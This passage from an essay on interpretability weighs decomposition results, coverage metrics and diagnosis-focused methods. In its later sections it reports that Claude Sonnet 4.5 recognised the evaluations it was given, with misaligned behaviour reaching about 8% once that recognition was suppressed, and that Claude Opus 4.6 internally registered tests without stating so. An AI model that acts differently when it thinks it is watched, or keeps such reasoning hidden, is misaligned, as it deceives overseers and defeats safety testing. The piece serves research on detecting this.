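| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
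| Only pieces with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the pieces it supposedly needed, the model did about as well as it had roughly a tenth of the way through training. The decline looks much less serious when measured as a rise in loss, from 2.71 to about 3. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already raised this problem with sparse autoencoders, arguing that an explanation might miss half or even 90% of a model's features and raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

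Bushnaq and colleagues have also explained less of the model than the table suggests, because reproducing a prediction with a few pieces is only the first step in explaining it. They traced just a few behaviours, such as choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets. They also didn't decompose the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of the model's parameters.

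The decomposition also doesn't fully meet its own condition. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination of unneeded pieces, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to be combined. They also doubt that complete robustness is the right target, since an extensive search can exploit faint noise in parts that hardly affect normal operation.

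### Diagnosing a behaviour and ruling one out

Whether these gaps matter depends on what researchers want to know. To explain why a model did something, they need only find a cause and confirm it by intervening, so a sufficient circuit may be enough even if it covers a tiny part of the model. To show that a model will never do something, they need to know that no part of it would produce the behaviour on any input, so any unexplained part or untested kind of input could be an exception.

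Repairing a behaviour is an intermediate case. As with the OR gate, one path can explain what happened, but removing it may not fix the problem.

The largest interpretability teams have recently moved towards diagnosis. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of models by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes investigating why models misbehaved and detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

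Some of the methods they favour don't need a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used such descriptions to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. They corroborated the findings with other methods, which matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

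Nanda and colleagues describe an earlier case at Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests but had become much better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This exposed a serious flaw in the tests, even though the researchers did not know how the model produced any of the behaviour.

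This is a strong argument for partial methods, but only for diagnosis. The intervention removed just part of the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could have been higher than 8%. It also couldn't reveal misbehaviour that the test scenarios wouldn't have prompted.

Ruling out a rare behaviour is much harder, and the usual measures of coverage hardly help. Suppose a dangerous behaviour affects one token in a million, and a description of the model gets those tokens so wrong that it adds 10 to the loss on each. The average loss then rises by

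10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001

This is a thousandth of the difference between the original model (2.71) and the best reconstruction in the table (2.72). A description could therefore match the model almost perfectly on average and still omit the mechanism that an auditor most needs to find.

Some researchers still think near-complete understanding is achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In one image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to at least 99%. Several of Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire are co-authors with Bushnaq on a method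 that assumes neurons are often the wrong units.

If Cammarata is right, the thousands of neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits would be much easier to understand, because each would have a readable meaning. Researchers would still have to work out how those neurons combine, which seems to change from prompt to prompt even within a single task.
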